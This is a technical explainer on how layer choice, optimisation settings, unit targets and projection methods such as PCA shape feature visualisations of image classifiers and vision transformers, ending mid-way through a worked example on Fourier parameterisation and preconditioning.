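# How layer choice, optimisation settings and projection methods change feature visualisations, and how to test them

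## What feature visualisations are and which choices shape them

Feature visualisation is a family of techniques for picturing what the inner parts of a neural network respond to. In the narrow sense, the term means images that a computer generates from scratch to activate one part of a network as strongly as possible. Researchers often present these images alongside two-dimensional plots in which each dot represents one input and nearby dots are meant to represent inputs with similar effects inside the network. Both kinds of picture are made by procedures with many settings, and different settings can produce different pictures of the same network, so anyone drawing conclusions from a picture has to know which settings were used.

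### One photograph in a small classifier

Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) trained Tiny VGG for the teaching tool described in *CNN Explainer*, and the network is small enough to follow step by step. It classifies 64 × 64 pixel colour images into ten everyday classes, including espresso, koala and school bus, with a modest validation accuracy of 70.8%. Suppose the image is a photograph of a cup of coffee.

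The photograph of the cup of coffee enters the network as 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The network transforms these numbers in steps called layers, each of which takes in the numbers from the step before and outputs new ones. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Between the convolutional layers are simpler ones: ReLU layers replace negative numbers with zero, and pooling layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small window. After the last pooling layer, the photograph has been reduced to a block of 13 × 13 × 10 = 1,690 numbers. The output layer combines these into ten class scores, called logits, and the softmax function converts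 the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

An activation is a neuron's output for a particular input. A channel is the set of outputs of one convolutional filter at all positions in the image. For example, the last pooling layer of Tiny VGG has ten channels, each a 13 × 13 grid of activations. Researchers use these terms loosely. Wang and colleagues call a whole grid a neuron, while Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that "unit" in the literature means either a channel or a single neuron. A broader definition is more convenient, in which a unit is any part of the network someone chooses to visualise, such as a neuron, a channel, a class output or a direction in activation space.

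The 1,690 activations of the coffee photograph can be treated as the coordinates of one point in a space of 1,690 dimensions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, define activation space as the set of all possible combinations of activations. Each photograph is a point in this space, and each neuron is an axis. A direction between the axes is a weighted mixture of neurons, and it can serve as a unit just as an axis can. Its activation for a photograph is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight.

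Directions that combine several neurons matter because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model meant to separate such mixtures. It is trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Older visualisation methods can be applied to these features and to other directions. *SALVE* (2025) describes optimised images for SAE features, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) does the same for directions that represent concepts such as boat or horse.

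### Images made to excite a unit

The plainest way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the unit's dataset examples, the real inputs that activate it strongly. These are realistic by construction, but they can be ambiguous. If the strongest example shows a bird on a branch, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out. Activation maximisation does without the dataset and searches, usually by gradient ascent, for an input that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible. The result is an optimised image. In its general form the search is for

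x∗ = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is a candidate image, which for Tiny VGG means 12,288 numbers. The term a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit when x goes through the network. R(x) is the regulariser, a score that rises as the image takes on properties the researcher wants to discourage, such as extreme pixel values. The number λ (lambda), zero or larger, sets how much that score counts against the activation. "Argmax" means the x that makes the whole bracket largest, and x∗ is that image.

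A neuron in the first layer shows what the parts of the formula do. Before the ReLU its activation is a plain weighted sum, a(x) = w·x, where w is its filter. Take the sum of squared pixel values as R. The slope of the bracket is then w − 2λx, which is zero at x∗ = w/(2λ). So the best image is the filter itself, and λ only sets its contrast. With λ = 0 there is no best image at all, since turning up the contrast raises the activation for ever. Deeper units allow no such tidy solution. Their activation, as a function of the image, can have many separate peaks, and the search has to start somewhere and climb:

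1. Freeze the network's weights and pick a unit, say the espresso logit.
2. Fill an image with random noise. A number called the seed fixes which noise.
3. Run the image through the network and record a(x) and R(x).
4. Compute the gradient, which gives for every number in the image how much the bracket would rise if that number went up slightly. Training a network uses the same calculation to change the weights; here only the image changes.
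5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image and go back to step 3, until the activation stops rising or a preset number of steps has passed.

Nguyen and colleagues write the formula without λ and instead give the activation and the regulariser separate step sizes in step 5. The ratio of these step sizes is equivalent to λ. They also show why people rarely leave R out. Without regularisation, their image for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier activates that output strongly but looks like coloured static.

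R can also be read as an assumption about what real images look like. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose drawing many images from a distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the activation of an SAE feature and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high activation. Taking the logarithm shows that the peak of this distribution is the x∗ of the formula above, with R(x) = −log p(x) and λ = 1/β. Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so every practical regulariser relies on an approximation of it, and a poor approximation adds artefacts to the image.

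### Origins and uses

In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned the search for such a preferred stimulus into an optimisation problem and named it activation maximisation. Their networks were small and trained without labels on handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. They kept the overall size of the image fixed, ‖x‖ = ρ, by rescaling it after every step instead of adding a penalty. Nine random starts per unit mostly gave roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, different starts no longer led to the same pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier images were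 so simple.

Later work moved to classifiers of ordinary photographs, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) was among the first examples. The resulting visualisations were hard to recognise, so *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularisers.

One use of feature visualisation is debugging. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order, a bug that accuracy figures might well hide, and the optimised images came out in the wrong colours. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. This only suggested that the network had learned to associate branches with birds, so they tested it by erasing the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still included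 a bird. Neuroscientists, from whom the technique was borrowed, have also used it to make stimuli for neurons in the brains of live macaques.

### Maps of activations

A map describes a whole layer and needs a good deal of data, unlike an optimised image, which describes about one unit and needs none. The projection method takes one vector per input and turns each vector into a point. For example, sending 500 photographs through Tiny VGG and recording the 1,690 activations of the last pooling layer for each gives a table of 500 rows and 1,690 columns. The projection method reduces this to 500 rows and two columns, which can be plotted. This discards most of the information, and the choice of method determines which part is kept.

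Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest such method. It first subtracts the average vector from every row, which centres the points on zero. As *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) describes, it then finds the unit-length direction along which the points vary most, followed by the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance. (In matrix terms, these are the two leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.) The dot products of a row with the two directions are its coordinates on the map. The result is the flat projection that spreads the points most widely. PCA has no random start and nothing to tune, and *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, a study of brain recordings, gives the lack of settings as its reason for using it. The popular alternatives t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed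 to keep near neighbours close together, have settings to choose and involve randomness.

### The choices in order

Someone who makes an optimised image decides on the following, roughly in this order:

1. The layer.
2. The unit, and how to boil it down to the single number a(x). For a channel this usually means averaging over positions; for a class it means taking the score before or after softmax.
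3. The parameterisation, meaning the numbers that the optimiser actually changes. They can be pixel values, or Fourier coefficients from which the program computes the pixels.
4. The optimiser, its step size and the number of steps. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps; Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000.
5. The regulariser and λ.
6. The seed, and how many seeds to try.
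7. Which results to show. Erhan and colleagues kept whichever of the nine runs reached the highest activation.

For a map the list runs differently:

1. The layer.
2. The inputs, both how many and of what kinds.
3. The way to make one vector out of the layer's output. For Tiny VGG one could keep all 1,690 numbers, or average each channel over its positions and keep ten.
4. Any rescaling of the columns. A column with large values will otherwise dominate the distances.
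5. The projection method.
6. Its settings, such as perplexity, which tells t-SNE roughly how many neighbours of each point to take into account.
7. The seed, if the method uses one.
8. The colours and labels on the finished plot.

The items affect one another. A λ that suits a unit with activations around 100 will be far too strong for one with activations around 1, so a change at the second step of the first list can make the setting at the fifth unsuitable. Nguyen and colleagues warn that networks of different depths often need different settings to give their best images. When two networks are compared, a difference between their images may therefore come from the settings.

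### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how little a picture changes when someone repeats the procedure with another seed, or with slightly different settings or data. Faithfulness is how correctly the picture represents what the network does or how its activations are arranged. Repeating the procedure measures stability. Testing faithfulness takes more work and requires evidence from outside the picture, so people may be tempted to treat a good stability result as a substitute.

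A toy case in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how that goes wrong. Imagine a group of brain cells that all follow one signal z(t), a bell-shaped bump in time, each cell i with its own strength cᵢ. At every moment the cells' responses form a vector, and as the bump rises and falls this vector moves out along a straight line and back again. A map of the moments ought to show a line. But suppose the researchers recorded the cells in different sessions, so that each cell's bump comes early or late by a small amount τᵢ. Then the response of cell i is approximately

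cᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ cᵢ z(t) + cᵢτᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump. The extra term is a pattern of its own, and PCA gives it an axis. Since the slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, the plotted moments now trace a loop, and a reader could easily take the loop for a second signal in the brain. There is only one. Repetition will not expose the mistake, because PCA has no seed and a fresh set of cells with fresh small delays gives a loop again. The map is stable and wrong.

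Optimised images can fail in a similar way. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if one can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data, and they built networks in which this happens. They deliberately manipulated these networks, so the result proves that a picture can fail to reflect a unit's behaviour, but doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary networks.

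Conversely, a visualisation can be unstable yet informative, which is less worrying but easy to misjudge. One neuron in GoogLeNet responds to several kinds of ball. Olah and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between several images of the same unit. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, likewise search for a batch of images that all excite a unit but differ from one another as much as possible. Suppose a plain search from ten seeds had produced a different ball nearly every time. The result would be unstable, although each image would be correct about the neuron. The main finding, that the neuron responds to balls in general, would come from comparing the runs, and a researcher who kept only the strongest image would report a detector for one kind of ball.

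## Choosing the layer and the unit to visualise

The GoogLeNet neuron that responds to balls is in one of the network's last layers, and the first layers contain nothing like it. A poor choice of target is easy to miss because an optimiser will produce an image for any value that has a gradient, even one with no distinct function in the network.

### From one neuron to a class probability

Write h[r, c, k] for the activation at row r and column c of channel k in the chosen layer, zₖ for the logit of class k, and pₖ for its probability. *Feature Visualization* sets out five targets that can serve as a(x), the number the search tries to raise:

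| Target | a(x) | What the image tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | h[r, c, k] | One copy of the pattern, in one place |
| A channel | Sum of h[r, c, k] over all r and c | The pattern repeated across the image |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | Sum of h[r, c, k]² over all r, c and k | A mixture of whatever the layer already responds to |
| A class logit | zₖ | Objects of the class or parts of them, often several copies |
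| A class probability | pₖ | The same class, usually less clearly |

A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the input image that can influence it. Pixels outside that patch have a gradient of zero, so optimising for a single neuron changes only that patch. Optimising for a channel rewards the same pattern at every position, so copies of it can appear across the image. Summing and averaging the channel's activations over positions favour the same patterns, but on a 14 × 14 grid the sum is 196 times the average, so the regularisation weight λ must also be 196 times as large to have the same effect.

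Squaring the activations in the layer target also makes the result depend heavily on the starting image. The gradient of h² is 2h times the gradient of h, so activations that are already strong get the most weight. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the layer target as a plain sum, which gives weak and strong activations equal weight. Two images labelled "layer" may therefore have been optimised for different targets.

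Class probabilities are the odd case. The softmax function computes them as

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [ exp(zₖ) + Σ exp(zⱼ) ], with the sum over all classes j other than k

Optimising an image for a class's probability can lower the other classes' logits instead of raising the target's. Suppose that Tiny VGG gives all ten classes a logit of 0 for the starting noise, so that espresso has a probability of 0.1. Raising the espresso logit to 5 increases the probability to about 0.94. Lowering the other nine logits to −5 has the same effect, because the probability depends only on the differences between logits. In the second case, the image holds no more evidence for espresso than the noise did, only evidence against other classes such as koala and school bus. Zhu and Cangelosi visualised logits for this reason, and Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from logits.

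It is less certain whether suppression of the other classes explains the poorer images. Olah and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that softmax is hard to optimise through. They tried a reformulation based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is generally easier to optimise, but it seemed no better than raw probabilities. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because the gradients of pₖ and log pₖ differ only in size, and Adam, the optimiser used for most of the article's images, largely cancels differences in size.

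Maximising the logit zₖ can produce an image that raises a similar class's logit just as much, because the objective doesn't penalise increases in other logits. To see what separates class k from class j, one can maximise zₖ − zⱼ instead.

### What GoogLeNet's layers show, and why

Channel images from GoogLeNet show edges in the first layer, then textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally whole objects in later layers. The earliest filters are Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that fade out towards the border, though *ESSI* (2026) describes results this easy to read as the exception. The middle and late layers consist of nine modules, each with several filter sizes side by side. In the third module, mixed4a, one unit responds to curves and another to fur. The fur unit's dataset examples include a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. A unit in the seventh module, mixed4e,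 responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and one in the eighth, mixed5a, detects balls. Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar order in MobileNet, a smaller network, with oriented edges in layers 1 to 3, honeycombs, grids and spirals in layers 5 to 8, and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes in layers 9 to 12.

Part of this order follows from arithmetic. Let r be the width of a neuron's receptive field in pixels, and let j be the distance in pixels between the receptive fields of neighbouring neurons. A layer with a window of width w and a step of s between window positions changes them as follows:

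r_new = r + (w − 1) · j and j_new = j · s

A single pixel has r = 1 and j = 1. For GoogLeNet, taking the widest filter in each module, the calculation runs:

| Layer | w | s | r | j afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | 2 | 1 + 6 · 1 = 7 | 2 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 7 + 2 · 2 = 11 | 4 |
| 3 × 3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 11 + 2 · 4 = 19 | 4 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 19 + 2 · 4 = 27 | 8 |
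| mixed3a | 5 | 1 | 27 + 4 · 8 = 59 | 8 |
| mixed3b | 5 | 1 | 59 + 4 · 8 = 91 | 8 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 91 + 2 · 8 = 107 | 16 |
| mixed4a | 5 | 1 | 107 + 4 · 16 = 171 | 16 |
| mixed4b | 5 | 1 | 171 + 4 · 16 = 235 | 16 |

The input image is 224 pixels wide, so a dog's head that fills half its width is 112 pixels wide. No neuron before mixed4a has a receptive field wide enough to cover the whole head, and a first-layer neuron's receptive field is only 7 pixels wide. These widths are upper limits. The region that strongly affects a neuron is usually smaller, because pixels in the middle of the receptive field connect to the neuron through many more paths than pixels at its border.

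If the channel image of a first-layer unit seems to contain a face, the face comes from the regulariser, a chance arrangement of small patterns, or the viewer, not from the unit. A quick check is to optimise the pixels directly for a single neuron, with no penalty and no random shifts of the image. Everything outside the neuron's receptive field should still be the starting noise.

Vision transformers (ViTs) have no such limit. A ViT cuts the image into patches and represents each by a vector called a token. The common ViT-B/16 model uses 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and each token has 768 numbers. The tokens pass through twelve blocks, each with an attention layer, where tokens exchange information, followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) points out that attention can combine information from the entire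 image even in the lowest layers.

ViTs nevertheless develop a similar order in training. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label each of the 768 output neurons in every block with the word that best fitted its dataset examples. Colour words dominated the first layer (19 neurons of one ViT were labelled "green"), but by the last layer words for objects, animals and plants had almost entirely replaced them. However, *Teaching Matters* (2023) found that the order in which ViTs process local and global information depends on how they were trained, so layer 6 of one ViT may correspond poorly to layer 6 of another.

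### Where in the block to read

A layer's name doesn't fully specify the target, because activations can be read before or after the ReLU. After the ReLU, an inactive neuron has an output and gradient of zero, so a search starting from noise that doesn't activate the neuron cannot progress. Before the ReLU, the neuron still has a gradient, and the negative values make it possible to search for the input that activates it least. For a channel target, a strongly negative position cancels a positive one elsewhere before the ReLU but contributes zero after it.

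Transformer blocks offer more places to choose from. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), which explains individual predictions, lists token representations, attention maps, attention outputs, feed-forward activations and residual stream outputs. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its result.

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) reports the main experiment on this choice, which maximised one entry of a layer's vectors, summed over all patches. For the queries, keys and values, the vectors that attention layers use to decide which tokens exchange what information, this produced high-frequency noise that looked much the same in early and deep layers. The feed-forward layer expands each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the smooth nonlinearity GELU and compresses the result back to 768. Images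 for the 3,072 numbers after the GELU, however, were readable and changed from textures in early layers to objects in deeper ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that 768 numbers are too few for everything a ViT has to represent, so each number mixes many concepts, and more so in deeper layers. They also visualised the inputs of the attention layers, which have 768 numbers too. The images from early layers made rough sense and those from deep layers did not, which is consistent with their explanation.

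There is another possible explanation, which their experiment doesn't rule out. An attention layer compares a query q with a key k through their dot product q · k. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys by the same rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the network would behave identically with completely different numbers in each coordinate. A single key coordinate then has no role of its own to visualise, however many there are. The GELU acts on each number separately, which ties the network's behaviour to those particular numbers. In a formula, the feed-forward layer outputs

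Σᵢ φ(x · wᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢ + b

where x is the token's vector, φ the GELU, wᵢ and vᵢ fixed vectors of weights, and bᵢ and b constants. Each hidden unit i is one number that decides how much of one fixed vector vᵢ the layer adds. Ghiasi and colleagues' gallery of 38 further models includes DeiT-tiny, whose feed-forward layer has 768 hidden units, as many as the keys that failed in the larger model. If those images are as readable as the gallery is meant to show, width alone can't be what matters, although a smaller network may also have fewer concepts to store.

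Later work partly agrees. Zhu and Cangelosi optimised entries of the 768-number block outputs and got dots, lines and stripes from layers 1 and 2 and more complex images by layer 5. However, they describe ViT images as generally harder to interpret than those of convolutional networks. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled slightly more than 300 of the 768 outputs in each layer. This count is little help in comparing how easy the layers are to read, because they kept the outputs whose match with their assigned word was above the layer's own average, which selects a similar share in every layer.

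The feed-forward units after the GELU are therefore the best-supported target for a first attempt on a ViT. Another disadvantage of residual-stream coordinates is that each block adds to the same running vector, so coordinate 300 after block 4 is partly the same quantity as coordinate 300 after block 5. Ghiasi and colleagues warn that images of the two can look alike for this reason.

### Neurons, random directions and learned features

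For a direction v, the target is a(x) = v · h(x), where h(x) is the layer's activations. The vector v should have length 1, since doubling it doubles a(x) and halves the relative effect of λ. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to prefer single neurons to other directions. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful in 2013, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that neurons were interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* reports, from experience, that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. The article's pictures of random directions are hand-picked, so they can't show how often such directions look interpretable. Elhage and colleagues have since argued that the answer depends on the architecture, which fits the difference between keys and GELU units.

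Chosen directions can work better than random ones. Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and got a black and white mosaic. Another common method is to train a linear classifier to separate activations of images with a concept, such as horses, from activations of images without it, and to use the classifier's weight vector as v. *Probing the Probes* tested this method by collecting images without horses that such a classifier had mistaken for horse images, then training a second classifier with those images labelled as horses. Over 148 concepts, the second kind of classifier reached 74% accuracy on the real concepts, against 81% for the ordinary kind, and the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of a "horse" direction may therefore represent what tends to surround horses. An optimised image of a fence and grass may well show the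 direction correctly, in which case the label "horse" is wrong. Such directions are also specific to the side of the nonlinearity where they were learned. Weights learned before a ReLU are roughly normally distributed, while those learned after it are mostly near zero with a few large values.

SAE features are directions learned without labels. The best evidence that they make better targets than neurons in ViTs comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three ViTs. Raters judged 640 displays per layer as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which showed features and which showed raw neurons. Features scored higher at every layer, both with the paper's authors and with 16 non-experts as raters. The displays showed real images and patches, though, so the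 result doesn't establish that *optimised* images of features are clearer. Feed-forward units may also compare better with SAE features than these raw neurons did. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found them nearly as interpretable as SAE features in language models.

The same ViT project found that showing whole dataset images can hide what an early-layer feature detects. These features often fire on only a few patches of an image, sometimes on a single one, which in ViT-B/16 is half a percent of the picture. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies neatly within the patch grid. Whole photographs that activate it would look randomly selected, and a reader might dismiss the feature as meaningless. Showing the patch where the feature fired makes the corner obvious. The project concluded that early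 features that seem uninterpretable are consistently interpretable at patch level.

Patches do not work for every feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that showing the most active images or tokens can fail for features that are not tied to one place, so it seems safest to show the patch and the whole image together.

An SAE describes only the location it was trained on, such as a feed-forward output or the residual stream. Its features can also be affected by feature absorption, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists among the standard things to check. For example, a general bird feature might not activate on ducks because a more specific duck feature has taken over that part of its direction. An image of the bird feature would then give a false idea of how the network represents birds.

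### The matching choices for maps

A map needs a vector for each point, and the choice of layer affects the map much as it affects an optimised image. An early layer is likely to group photographs by colour and texture, and a late one by object. To compare layers, one can fit a single map to all of them or a separate map to each, but positions on separate maps can't be compared directly because the maps share no axes. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) fits UMAP jointly across selected layers and leaves out the first layer because attention there mostly reflects the model's initialisation.

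Visualising a ViT also requires choosing tokens. In a middle layer, the patch tokens are a safer choice than the CLS token, which the classifier reads at the end, because the network barely needs the CLS token before the last block. When Ghiasi and colleagues kept it out of the first eleven blocks and added it only at the twelfth, the network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% normally. This doesn't prove that the CLS token holds no information in the earlier blocks. After the last block, nearly any token can be used, since the classifier's final layer was right 75.75% of the time on average when applied to single patch tokens without retraining. *SALVE*, for example, takes its ViT vectors from the final CLS token.

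An image's patch tokens can be combined into one vector or kept separate. Averaging them discards location and can hide local features. A feature with an activation of 10 on one patch out of 196, and zero elsewhere, has an average of about 0.05, which is lower than that of a feature with an activation of 0.1 on every patch. Taking the maximum over patches ranks the local feature higher instead. Keeping the patches separate preserves both location and local features, but 500 photographs become 98,000 points, and patches from one photograph may cluster simply because they share its lighting.

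Scaling affects how much each difference between vectors contributes to the distance between them. According to HackerNoon's *Why are vision transformers focusing on boring backgrounds*, a secondary summary of research, around 2% of patch tokens have abnormally long vectors. That would be about four patches per image in ViT-B/16. If they were ten times as long as the others, they would make up about a sixth of the total length going into an average. Dividing each vector by its length removes this effect, but also removes any information the length carried. Standardising each coordinate to the same variance keeps a few coordinates with large values from dominating the distance, but gives nearly constant, noisy coordinates as much weight as informative ones.

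### Depth or settings?

Using the same optimisation settings for an early unit and a deep unit can make their images differ even when both units respond to the same feature. Suppose that both respond to exactly the same fine stripes, and that each image is optimised to maximise gu − λu², where u is the contrast of the stripes, gu is the activation and λu² is the penalty. The best contrast is u = g/(2λ). If the deep unit's activations are on a scale ten times larger, its g is ten times larger, and under the same λ its image has ten times the contrast. A viewer would see a difference between layers that comes only from the scale of the activations.

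Layers are also harder to compare when their images were made with different optimisation settings. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) varied the jitter, a random shift of the image at each step, with depth. It used none in the early blocks it visualised, up to 4 pixels in the middle ones and up to 16 in the later ones, because with heavy jitter the chosen neuron did not reliably end up strongly active. A 16-pixel shift can move a pattern out of an early neuron's receptive field. But jitter also suppresses fine noise, so it may account for part of any difference in smoothness between the images for early and late blocks.

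Changing the optimisation settings can greatly change the picture of the same unit. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), one SAE feature of an image generator gave a muddy, crowd-like texture under weak regularisation and a cable-like structure under stronger random transformations. Dataset examples also contained the cable-like structure. If the two pictures had come from different layers, they would have looked like a progression from texture to object. Not all visualisations are this sensitive. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* found that images of class outputs in three convolutional networks were broadly stable over a thousandfold range of weight decay, a penalty on large values. However, class outputs are all at the same depth, so this result doesn't show whether other layers are as stable.

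Zhu and Cangelosi's comparison of networks is open to the same doubt. They suggest that larger models learn more abstract features, because their ViT images were more diffuse than those from MobileNet, a model about a twentieth of the size. But they used the same number of steps for every network and report that optimisation gets harder as models grow, so the ViT images may be diffuse partly because they needed more steps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that older methods already struggled with networks newer than VGG, and a poor image from a method at its limits is weak evidence about the layer.

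This objection doesn't overturn the general progression from textures to objects, because the evidence for it isn't limited to optimised images. Dorszewski and colleagues used only real images. Besides the labels, they measured the visual complexity of each neuron's five strongest examples and found that it rose with depth. A claim about two particular units needs its own test. The simplest is to visualise both units under both sets of settings, with λ adjusted to the scale of each unit's activations. If the deep unit's object turns into texture under the early unit's settings, the original pair of pictures can't support a claim about depth.

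## Setting the optimiser and the image parameterisation

The formula for x∗ defines a best image but gives no route to it, and the route affects which image the search finds.

### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Gradient ascent on raw pixels with no regulariser usually produces static like that in the "bell pepper" image. According to *Feature Visualization*, this happens even with a carefully tuned learning rate (the step size). If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit detects also appears, but the noise dominates it.

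Any image is a sum of waves of brightness and colour. Low-frequency waves rise and fall a few times across the image and make up its broad shapes, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, but plain ascent produces far too many high frequencies, which make up the noise.

Strided convolutions and pooling are part of the cause because of how they pass the gradient back to the pixels. A strided convolution moves its window by more than one pixel at a time. In GoogLeNet's first layer, the 7-pixel windows start 2 pixels apart, so along a row every other pixel lies in four windows and its neighbours lie in three. In two dimensions, a pixel lies in 16, 12 or 9 windows depending on its position. Even if all the weights were equal, some pixels would get a gradient 1.8 times as large as others right beside them, and the search would add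 this grid to the image at every step. Max pooling is more extreme because it passes the whole gradient to the largest number in each window and nothing to the rest. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes checkerboard patterns in the gradient as a property of most modern vision models.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* tentatively offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on strides. In the first layer, the five edge filters for the coarsest stripes had an average activation of 90 on real photographs, and the five for the finest stripes had an average of 5.4. For both kinds to have the same influence on a second-layer neuron, the weights from the fine filters must be about 17 times larger. The gradient travels back through the same weights, so it would favour fine stripes by the same factor.

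Uneven overlap can't fully explain the noise, because every pixel in a ViT belongs to exactly one patch. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) still found far more high-frequency energy in optimised images from a ViT than in photographs. The paper also notes that high-frequency patterns are less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. The noise therefore seems to come partly from the network's own sensitivity to these patterns. A better search can avoid the noise without reducing that sensitivity.

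### Optimising Fourier coefficients

The usual remedy is to let the optimiser change the strengths and positions of the waves instead of the pixels. One step of the search then goes as follows:

1. Take one complex number z for each frequency and colour channel. Its size sets the strength of the wave, and its angle, called the phase, sets where the crests fall. At the start these numbers are random.
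2. Multiply each z by a fixed scale that shrinks as the frequency f rises, roughly 1/f.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform, which adds up the waves and gives three numbers per pixel.
4. Multiply the three numbers at each pixel by a 3 × 3 colour matrix.
5. Squash the results into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, so that they are valid pixel values.
6. Run the image through the network, compute the gradient of a(x) back through all these operations, and update the z's.

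The scale in the second operation comes from photographs, where the strength of a wave is roughly proportional to 1/f. Dividing out that trend gives a typical photograph z's of similar size at all frequencies. The Fourier transform also removes correlations between positions. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, but because this tendency is about the same everywhere in an image, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated.

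Colours need separate treatment because red, green and blue values rise and fall together as the light changes. Olah and colleagues measured the covariance matrix Σ of the three colours in the training images and computed its Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ. L serves as the colour matrix because multiplying uncorrelated numbers by it gives colours with the correlations found in photographs.

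Optimising the z's can still reach any image that the pixel search could reach, including static if it runs for enough steps. The parameterisation affects how large each kind of change to the image is at every step.

### A different steepest direction

Let x₁ be the strength of a coarse wave in the image and x₂ the strength of a wave ten times finer. The optimiser changes u₁ and u₂ instead, where x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = u₂/10. Suppose the gradients of the activation with respect to x₁ and x₂ both equal 1, so the same small increase in either strength raises the activation by the same amount.

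Changing u₂ by 1 changes x₂ by 1/10, so the gradient with respect to u₂ is 1/10. Plain gradient ascent with learning rate η moves u₂ by η/10, which moves x₂ by η/100. The factor of 1/10 applies twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion back to the image. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so it moves u₁ and u₂ by about the same amount, and the factor applies only in the conversion.

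| Search | Step in x₁ | Step in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent without scaling | η | η |
| Plain ascent with scaling | η | η/100 |
| Adam with scaling | about η | about η/10 |

All three steps raise the activation, and each is the steepest under a different measure of distance. Changing this measure is called preconditioning. If the image is x = Su for some matrix S, plain gradient ascent on u with step size η changes x by ηSSᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to x, so the preconditioner is SSᵀ.

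For colours, S is L and the preconditioner is Σ itself. With two channels of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a gradient g = (1, 1), which raises both channels, gives a step of η(1.9, 1.9). A gradient g = (1, −1), which raises one channel and lowers the other, gives a step of η(0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times faster than the contrast between the two colours, so garish tints develop more slowly.

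Adam itself preconditions the gradient. On raw pixels, its first step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, however small the pixel's gradient. This is the direction of steepest ascent when distance is measured by the largest change to any single pixel, and *Feature Visualization* shows that using this measure increases high frequencies. Adam on raw pixels may therefore produce even more noise than plain gradient ascent.

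### How the same objective leads to different images

Now suppose that the unit responds to either wave but less to the two together:

a = x₁ + x₂ − ½x₁² − ¼x₂² − 2x₁x₂, where neither x₁ nor x₂ can go below zero

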